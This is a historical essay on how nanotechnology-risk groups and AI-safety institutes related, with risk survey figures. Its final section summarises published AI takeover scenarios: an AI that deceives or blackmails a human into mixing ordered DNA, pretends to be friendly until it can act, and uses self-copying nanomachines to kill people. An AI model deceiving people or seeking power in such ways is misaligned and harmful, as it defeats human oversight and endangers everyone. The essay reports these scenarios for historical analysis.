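Foresight promoted nanotechnology as well as warning about it. It ran technical conferences, gave prizes for progress towards molecular machines, and in 2005 announced a roadmap for the technology with the research organisation Battelle. From 2005 to 2009 it called itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute. It was never rich, and Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that looked into the subject in 2014 and 2015, put its 2013 revenue at $814,135. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research body close to Foresight, took in $2,194 that year.

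The Foresight Institute began to broaden its focus in February 2009, when it made J. Storrs (Josh) Hall its president. Hall had shown its members a draft on machine ethics in 2000. In *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009), the institute introduced him as a writer on nanotechnology, AI and machine ethics, and announced that it would examine "transformative technologies".

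By 2025 Foresight was spending far more, and mostly on AI. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a notice with a deadline in September 2025, offered a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, about six times Foresight's revenue in 2013. The money was for AI security, neurotechnology, safe interaction among many AI systems, and automated research and forecasting, but not for nanotechnology.

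When Foresight's recent funding calls mention nanotechnology, they present it as something for AI to speed up. *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* lists it last of seven areas. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, puts "automated nanotechnology" under one of three headings, along with brain emulation and several kinds of biology. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000. Reviewers consider, among other things, how far a project would reduce existential risk from AI, and earlier recipients include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI. A chemist who wants to build molecular machines can still apply to the institute, which Drexler founded, but is expected to use AI and to explain how the work helps with AI risk.

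### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. In its first press release, the Center (2003) described Treder as a business professional who had managed technology and communications companies. Phoenix did most of the technical writing. In *Revolution in a Box*, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2006) reported that Phoenix and Treder had told him that nobody at the Center was paid and that both of them had taken on the work in place of professional careers.

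The two volunteers published papers and a newsletter, wrote columns for the website Nanotechnology Now, and gave a presentation at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Cascio later joined them as director of impacts analysis and helped write a set of stories about how different countries might develop the technology. In ScienceBlog's *Scenario series depicts nanotech revolution*, he explained that readers were meant to test a policy against several of the stories, not treat them as predictions, since a policy that looks robust in one future may be dangerous in another.

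It is not clear exactly when the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology stopped operating. In November 2007 its home page, *Nanotechnology Research*, described it as "completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions". Treder was still its executive director in July 2008, according to *Mike Treder*, his speaker's biography for the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford. He later became managing director of IEET, the transhumanist think tank that had published his essay on war. Phoenix was still using the title of research director in August 2014, but Open Philanthropy could find no figures for the Center's revenue or assets.

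The most likely reason the Center declined is that it could not pay salaries. It told Cascio in 2006 that it needed to grow quickly, and nothing suggests that it did. Phoenix and Treder may have stopped the work because they needed an income, even if their views on nanotechnology had not changed.

### The two institutes that studied AI

The Singularity Institute was also small, but it had wealthier donors. Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, was its main backer at first, and the investor Peter Thiel later became one of its largest donors. It could therefore pay Yudkowsky to work on AI, while Phoenix and Treder worked unpaid. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In 2023 and 2024 its leaders concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and they turned from technical research towards policy and public communication.

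Bostrom's institute had the advantage of being part of Oxford University, where it belonged to the philosophy faculty and to what is now the Oxford Martin School. The author James Martin founded the school with a gift of more than £70 million, which was for the whole school, not just the institute. The institute hired people from both sides of the old discussion, including Drexler. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

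Neither institute was set up to work on nanotechnology, but Bostrom's gave people who had worked on it an academic base, which the Center never had.

### A paper and the people it thanked

Bostrom first presented his paper on existential risks in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a meeting of Foresight's Senior Associates, who were its regular donors. He was then in the philosophy department at Yale. On 12 May, he announced a written version on the Extropians list and said he would present it again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin.

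Bostrom also sent a note to Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He said the paper gave destructive uses of nanotechnology "particular attention" and asked whether it might develop into a white paper for Foresight. A nanotechnology charity could therefore have published the paper that defined existential risk and argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology. The paper appeared instead in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The same journal published Phoenix's nanofactory design, as Treder announced in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*.

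In the published version, Bostrom thanks 13 people for comments and six for discussions. Six of the 19 had a clear connection with this history:

| Person | Position in 2001 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Atkins | Co-founder of the Singularity Institute | Stayed on as a director |
| Mike Treder | Businessman | Co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology |
| Robert Freitas | Researcher at Zyvex | Moved to the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing |
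| Mark Gubrud | Physicist at the University of Maryland | Campaigned against autonomous weapons |
| Robin Hanson | Economist at George Mason University | Also became a research associate of Bostrom's Oxford institute |
| Bill Joy | Chief scientist of Sun Microsystems | Became a venture capitalist |

The acknowledgements include a founder of the AI charity and Treder, a founder of the nanotechnology one, but being thanked together doesn't show that they belonged to a single movement. Treder can't have been speaking for the Center, which would not exist for another 20 months. The acknowledgements also include the philosopher Peter Singer, who had no part in either cause. Thanks in a paper prove only that the author was in touch with somebody by a certain date and found the contact useful, or wished to be polite. They don't show that the person agreed with the paper, which parts the person read,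 or whether the people thanked knew one another.

Other evidence strengthens some of these links. Bostrom cites Freitas on replicators and Gubrud on arms races, so he had used their work as well as their comments. Foresight's donors had come to Palo Alto to hear about the future of technology, so Bostrom must have expected people interested in nanotechnology to be a good audience for a paper about extinction in general. This is better evidence of how close the two groups were than any name in the acknowledgements.

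### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Joy was the best-known person on Bostrom's list because of his April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had read *Engines of Creation* and had raised ethical questions at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might never work. He changed his mind after hearing Kurzweil describe a future of intelligent robots in 1998 and learning the following year that electronics made from single molecules was becoming practical. He now thought that by 2030 people might have computers a million times as powerful as the desktop computers of 2000.

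Joy did not treat nanotechnology as a separate danger. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanobots alike because they could all copy themselves. He added that a small group could use them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He therefore proposed a single remedy, which he called relinquishment. People would give up research that was too dangerous, inspectors would check compliance, and scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath.

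Replies to Joy came quickly. Merkle, then at Zyvex, answered him on 1 April at a symposium in Stanford. John Seely Brown of Xerox and the historian Paul Duguid argued that Joy's forecast left out society, as if laws and institutions would not change while the machines improved. Kurzweil accepted relinquishment only for narrow categories, and gave as an example Foresight's rule against replicators that can survive in nature.

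That rule came from the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology, which Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had begun drafting at a workshop in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. Bostrom cites version 3.7, from June 2000. The drafters had in mind the rules that biologists had accepted for work on recombinant DNA. Their main requirements were these:

- Nobody should build an artificial replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
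- Replicators should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside.
- A machine that carries its own blueprint should store it in encrypted form, so that any copying error scrambles the blueprint and the machine can't evolve.
- Replicating systems should leave an audit trail.
- Developers should share the means of molecular manufacturing only with people who have agreed to the Guidelines, although anyone may have the products.

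The encryption rule is the cleverest of these. It would keep a safe design from accidentally evolving into the kind of replicator Drexler had feared, one that outcompetes living things. Evolution needs small errors that leave most of a design working. With encryption, one wrong digit would turn the whole blueprint into nonsense, so a faulty copy couldn't reproduce.

The Guidelines offer much less protection against malice. They were voluntary, and a government that wanted weapons had no reason to follow them. Nobody yet had a replicator they could apply to, either. They reached some readers outside the movement. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, devoted a section of an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* to them. But they contain no rule about what goals a machine should have. Someone writing safety rules for an AI could borrow the audit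 trail and perhaps the limits on sharing, but would have to write the rest from scratch.

### From central control to hobbyists

The Center tried to deal with deliberate misuse. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, January 2003) proposed that molecular manufacturing should take place only inside fairly large, sealed nanofactories under central control. Each factory would make only products that the central authority permitted. Phoenix and Treder argued that such a factory "would pose no inherent danger", so ordinary people could have one and enjoy most of the benefits. Drexler similarly suggested to Open Philanthropy a decade later that designers could limit a nanofactory to a range of products that excluded weapons.

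The plan has two weaknesses. The authority that decides what every factory on Earth may make would be extremely powerful, and the Center itself came to list oppressive world government among the dangers of nanotechnology. The plan also works only if nobody builds an unrestricted factory first, which is presumably why the Center wanted to move fast. Phoenix and Treder told Cascio that their position was between resignation and relinquishment, and that they wanted molecular manufacturing as soon as responsible people could develop it safely. They thought irresponsible people would go ahead if responsible people held back.

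They made the same point about the precautionary principle, which they split into two forms. The strict form forbids any action that might pose a risk, and they rejected it because it leaves out the risks of doing nothing. They accepted the active form, which requires people to look for the least risky plan that could realistically work.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI early because it might control nanotechnology. Phoenix and Treder of the Center wanted nanotechnology itself early, in the right hands, and their plan didn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence. As policy, this is the clearest case of a separate strand in the period.

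By 2006 they were already less confident about control. They told Cascio that keeping nanofactories out of private hands would have to be enforced worldwide, which was probably impossible and certainly oppressive. They also defended open-source design. Openness could lead to both new weapons and new defences, but they thought suppressing it would probably prevent more defences than weapons.

In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes that the charity evaluator made for Open Philanthropy, Phoenix compared two ways the technology might arrive. A government could build it in a secret project, perhaps within ten years and without warning, or hobbyists and academics could develop it piece by piece in public, probably starting from self-assembling DNA. He now considered the second route safer because progress would be gradual and less likely to give one country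 a decisive lead. The notes record that this reversed his earlier position.

### The Center's task force

In August 2005 the Center announced a task force to study how molecular manufacturing would affect society. IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005) names four of its members: Bostrom, Kurzweil, the science-fiction writer David Brin, and Jerry Glenn, who directed a futures project linked to the United Nations University. The Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the Society of Police Futurists International also took part. Bostrom chaired IEET, where Treder was a fellow, and was setting up his own institute in Oxford that year.

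The task force grew to more than 60 people. Its first project was about 20 essays in which members described what worried them most about molecular manufacturing. The journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* was to print them in March 2006. Even in the specialists' own project, the subjects included AI, along with economics, security and human enhancement.

The task force was meant to go on to recommend policies, but the essays are its main known result. Its members were well known but had little to do, and membership involved less work for Bostrom than directing an institute did. His membership shows that he took the subject seriously, but doesn't make him one of the people who did most of the work on it.

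### How official bodies treated the fear

Official bodies mostly set the fear aside. In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The two academies reported in July 2004 that they had found nothing in the scientific literature to suggest that molecular machines of Drexler's kind were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies wanted to develop them. The academies were much more concerned about fine particles that people might breathe in.

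Open Philanthropy later examined the basis for this judgement. The sources cited in the British report's two pages on molecular machines are the letters between Drexler and Smalley, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Open Philanthropy also thought those pages were about free-moving assemblers rather than factories, though Drexler had given up such assemblers. The British authors had therefore rejected the older and weaker version of the idea after a fairly brief look.

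In the United States, a National Research Council committee gave the question four pages in a 2006 review requested by Congress. The committee found that nobody could predict how well such machines would perform. It said Drexler's work was hard to judge because scientists usually look for new knowledge and engineers usually design things that can be built soon, whereas Drexler was calculating what might be possible one day. It found no specific error in his calculations and recommended funding experiments that could test them.

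Phoenix gave a less flattering explanation for officials' lack of enthusiasm. He told GiveWell that from the mid-1990s, scientists who worked on molecular manufacturing found that it limited their careers. He said that some colleagues thought it impossible, and that leaders of the government's nanotechnology programme and the industry's trade body feared the whole field would lose its funding if people talked of disaster. Phoenix had an interest in this explanation, since he belonged to the group that lost. But Smalley had openly worried about public support, so this motive was real.

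### Oxford in July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute's Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2008, covered both nanotechnology and AI. Its *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) groups the talks under "Contexts", "Hostile Acts", "Nature" and "Unintended Consequences". The last group begins with Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing, followed by Yudkowsky on AI. The organisers also surveyed participants about the chance of various disasters.

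Treder and Phoenix warned of a fast arms race that could lead to global war, and thought some form of international regulation might be necessary. They could not say how long people had to prepare, and they asked for more studies. Yudkowsky argued that people overlook intelligence as a force in their future because it is hard to analyse, even though it produced civilisation.

The shared heading means less than it might seem to, because it also covers a talk on climate change and another on what to do when the chance of an error in a calculation exceeds the tiny probability it was meant to estimate. An arms race is also not an unintended consequence in the same sense as a leak of grey goo. Treder and Phoenix could just as well have spoken under "Hostile Acts", with the two talks on nuclear weapons.

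The full conference programme has 21 abstracts, one about nanotechnology and one mainly about AI. Most of the others deal with subjects such as asteroids, exploding stars, influenza and insurance. In 2008 nanotechnology and AI were still curiosities of about equal standing, each with its own specialists. Yudkowsky gave a second talk, on how to think rationally about the end of the world. Hanson also spoke, as did James Hughes, who had founded IEET with Bostrom. Transhumanists were a minority at the conference, but Treder, Phoenix and Yudkowsky would all have known plenty of people there.

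### Why Open Philanthropy did not fund the field

Six years later, the two subjects no longer had equal standing. Open Philanthropy was choosing which global risks to spend money on, and it investigated nanotechnology because general surveys of such risks kept mentioning it and few donors or governments seemed to be paying attention. GiveWell first published the inquiry in June 2015 as *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

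Nick Beckstead, who prepared the inquiry, talked to five people: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientist who advised Open Philanthropy. The inquiry discloses that Beckstead had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead called it a shallow investigation and did not try to settle the technical dispute.

Beckstead found several reasons to wait. Scientists did not agree on whether the technology was possible, and policy research would have little effect until they did. Helping them agree might speed up the technology's development, and he wasn't sure that would be good. The people he interviewed also thought that a careful observer would very likely notice if dangerous machines were close to being developed. He concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk".

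The inquiry mentions a possible exception to this last argument, since a secret government project might give no warning. Some people would expect to notice if leading chemists stopped publishing, but Phoenix pointed out that a government could hire competent scientists whom nobody was watching. The interviewees disagreed about how plausible such a project was, so the case for waiting depends partly on a question about government secrecy and funding that none of them could answer.

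They also disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that dangerous or transformative machines might be possible within ten years, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected them later. The ten years have passed without the investment or the machines, so neither forecast has been tested.

Phoenix guessed that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on molecular manufacturing. The American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but nearly all of it was for other work. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years, or $15 million a year, would make the field grow significantly.

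Perhaps the most telling difference from AI was what donors could fund. Drexler knew of no technical research programme that would make nanotechnology safer. According to the inquiry, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another charity, the Future of Life Institute, had each proposed one for AI. Donors could therefore pay researchers to start on a list of AI problems, while for nanotechnology they could pay for meetings about whether it was possible. Open Philanthropy later made AI one of its main causes. In 2017 it gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million over three years, more per year than Phoenix's estimate for the whole of molecular manufacturing.

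### Who carried each concern

Nanotechnology risk had its own people for a time. None of the founders of Foresight or the Center founded the Singularity Institute, and neither Foresight nor the Center existed to make AI safe. Phoenix and Treder put years of unpaid work into a danger that Yudkowsky saw mainly as a deadline. They could have joined the work on AI instead, since the Singularity Institute was already two years old when they started.

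But people on both sides had roles in each other's organisations. Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of Foresight, Bostrom sat on the Center's task force, and Treder went to work for a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded. These ties are stronger than being on the same mailing list, but weaker than sharing paid staff. Bostrom comes closest to linking the two sides, though his own institutions dealt with the future in general.

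People also moved mostly from nanotechnology to AI. Foresight, Hall and Drexler all moved towards AI, and Gubrud turned to the control of robotic weapons. Freitas stayed with molecular machines, but no prominent AI researcher in this circle left to work on the dangers of nanotechnology. From 1986 to 2000, Foresight was almost the only organisation in the field. Between 2002 and about 2008, nanotechnology and AI risks each had a separate charity. After the Center faded, nobody worked mainly on the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

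## Surveys and ranked lists of risks

Some people in this circle ranked the dangers by probability or put percentages on them. Their lists show how much weight they gave nanotechnology compared with AI, and later lists show how that changed.

### Bostrom's order of extinction scenarios

In "Existential Risks", Bostrom divided disasters into four classes. He called sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but never progress much further. In a "shriek", a more advanced civilisation appears but achieves only a sliver of what was possible, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses whatever made it valuable. He listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. The first six were:

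1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation that contains our world
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo

Asteroids and comets came tenth, and runaway global warming came last.

Bostrom meant the order "more to provide a basis for further discussion" than as a firm claim. He gave no percentages for the separate scenarios, so the list doesn't show how far ahead of superintelligence he placed nanotechnology. His only figure was for all existential risks together, and he thought it would be misguided to put their combined probability below 25 per cent.

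The ranking also depends on how Bostrom drew the categories. "Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology" covers both a lone attacker who releases replicators and an arms race between states, and a broad category will tend to rank above a narrow one. He split the danger from superintelligence into one bang and three kinds of shriek: an uploaded mind that makes itself superintelligent and takes over, a superintelligence that carries out faulty goals, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule the world. None of the shrieks is mainly about nanotechnology. Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability, so someone who added up the superintelligence risks might have ranked them above nanotechnology.

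### The Oxford survey of 2008

Bostrom's institute collected percentages six years later, at its conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. The figures are medians, so half of the answers to each question were at or below the number shown:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
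|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

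Survey respondents rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as equally likely to cause extinction, and more likely than any other risk. They rated nanotechnology accidents one-tenth as likely as nanotechnology weapons to do so, consistent with the specialists' own shift in concern from grey goo to war.

The rows for nanotechnology weapons and AI have different shapes. For weapons, the chance of extinction is a fifth of the chance of a million deaths. For AI it is half, and the chance of extinction is the same as the chance of a billion deaths. Respondents seem to have pictured nanotechnology as a weapon that could kill any number of people, and AI as something that would either be contained or kill everyone. (Dividing one median by another is crude, since the middle answers may come from different people.)

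Speakers at the conference drew much the same contrast. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a journalist's report on the event, Yudkowsky warned of AI that "Failure kills you immediately", with no final battle and nowhere to hide. Treder and Phoenix talked about cheap, powerful weapons, mass unemployment and a possible world dictatorship, most of which people could survive. The talks may have influenced the survey answers, depending on when people filled in the form.

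The survey was an informal questionnaire for anyone attending the conference, where most speakers worked on neither nanotechnology nor AI, so its results can't be treated as expert opinion. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered. They warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and mentioned several biases that could have affected them.

They also excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank to mean zero. Suppose that 60 people answered the question on nanotechnology weapons and another 20 skipped it because they agreed with Smalley that such machines were impossible. Counting those 20 as zeros would move the median from about the 30th-lowest of the 60 answers to about the 20th-lowest. This problem is probably worse for nanotechnology than for war or disease, since nobody doubts that wars and diseases exist.

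### Nanotechnology on later lists

The Future of Humanity Institute soon began to describe the danger in different terms. Its 2014 policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, opens with four examples: synthetic biology, geoengineering, AI and "distributed manufacturing", which could spread nuclear weapons more widely. That last term would cover 3D printers as well as nanofactories.

Nanotechnology still had its own entry the following year in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), a report for the Sweden-based Global Challenges Foundation. The report gave two probabilities for most of its twelve risks, generally over the next hundred years. One was for an "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies or that civilisation collapses and never recovers. The other was for reaching a threshold from which an infinite impact could follow.

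| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0–10% | 0–10% |

Pamlin and Armstrong defined nanotechnology as atomically precise manufacturing and worried mainly that small groups could use it to build large arsenals, perhaps including nuclear bombs. They thought nanotechnology was likely to cause extinction only indirectly, if civilisation collapsed and the survivors failed to rebuild. They wrote that this kind of manufacturing does not involve grey goo, an idea they blamed for "significant misunderstanding". They thanked Drexler, among others.

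Pamlin and Armstrong's figure of 0.01 per cent for infinite impact includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, yet it is 550 times smaller than the 5.5 per cent total of the 2008 survey's two nanotechnology rows. They called their numbers placeholders, however, and gave no calculation that leads from their sources to 0.01 per cent. Their report also isn't an independent check on the survey, because they listed the survey among their sources for both nanotechnology and AI. Their only other source for AI was a blog post, and they noted that the existing estimates came from a small group that included many AI enthusiasts.

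In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, about ten percentage points of that come from AI and three from engineered pandemics, with unforeseen and "other" human-made risks making up most of the rest. Nanotechnology is among the "other" risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that Ord gave a single combined figure of about 1 in 50 for nanotechnology, dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

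So Ord's own estimate for nanotechnology could be anywhere from almost nothing to 2 per cent. At least one of the five risks must account for 0.4 percentage points or more, four times his estimate for nuclear war, but that risk might be dystopias rather than nanotechnology. His policy and research recommendations include measures against nuclear war and climate change but none aimed specifically at any of the five.

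The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not include nanotechnology as a separate cause of extinction. Over four months in 2022, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its main questions covered extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, non-human causes such as asteroids, and all causes together. Forecasters who feared nanotechnology could raise their estimate for the total, but readers of the results could not tell that nanotechnology was the reason. Karger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Forecasting existential risks* that the forecasters disagreed most about AI and hardly converged after months of debate.

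Nanotechnology still has its own question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks what would cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, if one happened by 2100. In November 2025 forecasters gave nanotechnology a 2 per cent chance of being the cause, and AI 28 per cent. The nanotechnology figure had been 3 per cent in forecasts stored eleven months earlier. Only eight more people had forecast on the nanotechnology question since then, for a total of 183, compared with 434 for AI.

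### Lower estimates or a missing row

Nanotechnology may have dropped down these lists because people came to think it was less dangerous, or because survey writers stopped asking about it.

| Year | How the list treats nanotechnology | Figure for nanotechnology | Figure for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Two entries | First and sixth | Fourth |
| 2008 | Two rows | 5% and 0.5% | 5% |
| 2015 | One row | 0.01% | 0–10% |
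| 2020 | Shares a row with four other risks | At most 2% | 10% |
| 2022 | No extinction question of its own | None | Has its own question |
| 2025 | One question | 2% of catastrophes | 28% of catastrophes |

The 2015 and 2025 figures are the most useful here because nanotechnology kept its own entry and still scored low. The Metaculus forecasts also give a rough upper limit on the chance of near-extinction from nanotechnology. A separate group of 83 forecasters gave a 48 per cent chance that a nanotechnology catastrophe, if one happened, would kill at least 95 per cent of humanity. Even if a global catastrophe of some kind were certain, the limit would be 0.02 × 0.48, or just under 1 per cent. That is less than a fifth of the 2008 figure, and nanotechnology's removal from the questionnaire can't explain the difference.

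The 48 per cent figure is close to that of the 2008 Oxford survey, in which the estimated chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause extinction was half the chance that they would kill a billion people. The death tolls used as starting points are similar, since a tenth of humanity is now about 800 million people. People apparently still think a nanotechnology disaster would be terrible but no longer think one is likely, which is consistent with nobody having managed to build the technology.

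Estimates therefore seem to have fallen before the row was merged and removed. But the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Nobody has asked the same people the 2008 questions again. The conference audience included people who had chosen to hear about molecular manufacturing, whereas Metaculus forecasters choose their questions on a public website, so some of the fall may reflect different respondents rather than people changing their minds. Ord also thought that each of his estimates could easily be three times too low or too high. Tripling his 2 per cent would bring it above the 2008 figure, though only if nanotechnology accounted for the whole row.

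A risk's absence from a survey is poor evidence that people thought it unlikely. The 2008 form had no row for climate change or asteroids, so respondents wrote them in. The 2022 tournament's main round had no question about extinction from engineered diseases because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

The layout of a questionnaire can also change the answers. People tend to give a higher total when a form divides a danger into parts, which Sandberg and Bostrom listed as "unpacking bias". Their form had two rows for nanotechnology and only one for AI, which may have inflated nanotechnology's combined figure. Ord's table put nanotechnology in the same row as aliens. An experimenter could measure the effect by giving half of a group a form with a nanotechnology row and the other half a form without one, then comparing the totals for extinction from any cause.

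### Separate rows, same respondents

The 2008 respondents distinguished nanotechnology weapons from AI. They gave the two different chances of killing a million people, and implied that they would kill in different ways. This supports the view that nanotechnology risk was a separate subject.

The survey doesn't show that different people feared nanotechnology and AI, since the same participants could estimate both risks, just as Bostrom had ranked both himself. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers to each question but did not link one person's answers across questions. The medians would look the same whether the people who gave nanotechnology 20 per cent also gave AI 20 per cent or gave AI nothing.

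The 2022 tournament suggests that the first pattern is more likely. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that forecasters who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear weapons. If nanotechnology followed the same pattern in 2008, the people most afraid of it were also the most afraid of AI. The two fears could still be separate ideas, because some people are more pessimistic about everything. A researcher would need the original 2008 forms to find people who held one fear without the other.

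The respondents' policy suggestions don't help separate the groups either, because Sandberg and Bostrom summarised views on nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement together. Some respondents wanted to avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted crash programmes to get them into the right hands and use them against other catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had proposed much the same for AI, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had done so for nanofactories.

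## What later AI-risk writing kept

Nanotechnology had largely dropped out of surveys of extinction risk by 2022, but people writing about AI still used it in their arguments. Some described it as a tool a superintelligence would build. Others reused strategic ideas that earlier futurists had developed with assemblers in mind. A resemblance between two arguments is weak evidence that one came from the other, because people thinking about powerful technologies can easily reach the same idea independently. The evidence is stronger when the later text cites the earlier one or repeats its details.

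### From rival danger to instrument

In his AI chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered how a program with no body could quickly get the means to act on the world. One route he imagined has five steps:

1. The AI learns how chains of amino acids fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and send them by courier.
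3. It pays, blackmails or deceives somebody into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins form a crude machine that accepts instructions, as a ribosome does, perhaps in the form of sound from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds better machines, which build better ones still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that the AI might take about a week to do all this once it had solved the protein problem. He had already sketched the mail-order step in 2001, and the idea of using protein machines to build tougher ones comes from *Engines of Creation*. He thought nanotechnology would suit an AI that needed to act quickly because its basic operations are fast and atoms provide a ready supply of precise parts.

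In *The Plan to Singularity*, human engineers would build the assemblers, governments would use them in war, and AI would rescue humanity. In the 2008 chapter, the AI builds them for itself. Slow progress in chemistry is reassuring if the danger comes from human laboratories, but if it comes from an AI that can do decades of research in days, slow human progress is reassuring only if it reveals obstacles that more intelligence can't remove.

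Bostrom repeated the five steps in *Superintelligence* (2014) and credited them to Yudkowsky, so he certainly took them from him. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the takeover Bostrom described, in which a seed AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly. For the last phase, Bostrom imagined tiny factories all over the globe simultaneously releasing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots, though he thought a superintelligence could probably find something more effective. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* credited him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from "the margins of academic thought".

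Yudkowsky returned to the route in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The revised版 version on the website of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, keeps the emailed DNA and the unsuspecting helper. The resulting nanofactory makes "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread on the jet stream, enter people's blood and attack on a timer. Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology as his example because others have analysed in detail the minimum it should be able to do.

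The list also includes nanotechnology as a possible means of preventing an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds a safe AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is an AI that makes nanomachines to destroy every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would need to be. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002 for using force to stop the spread of assemblers.

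The fullest recent account is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its central argument, which Drexler made in 1986, is that engineers can reach designs that evolution can't. If an improvement needs five genes at once and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so even a very useful combination has almost no chance of spreading. Evolution is also mostly limited to proteins, which weak forces fold into shape. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule, and the forces that hold a folded protein together are at best a tenth as strong. Evolution needs weak bonds because they let a mutation alter a protein without ruining it, but engineers don't have that constraint.

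Yudkowsky and Soares cite Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) and the replicators that, in Freitas's calculations, would black out the sky within days. They add a way replicators could kill nearly everyone without consuming the biosphere. The replicators could drift through the air until nearly everyone had inhaled one, then all release a tiny dose of botulinum toxin at the same time. Freitas had presented his replicators along with ways to detect and fight them, but in the supplement Yudkowsky and Soares use replicators to illustrate how a machine with a few months' lead could destroy every competitor.

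### The chemistry of "diamondoid bacteria"

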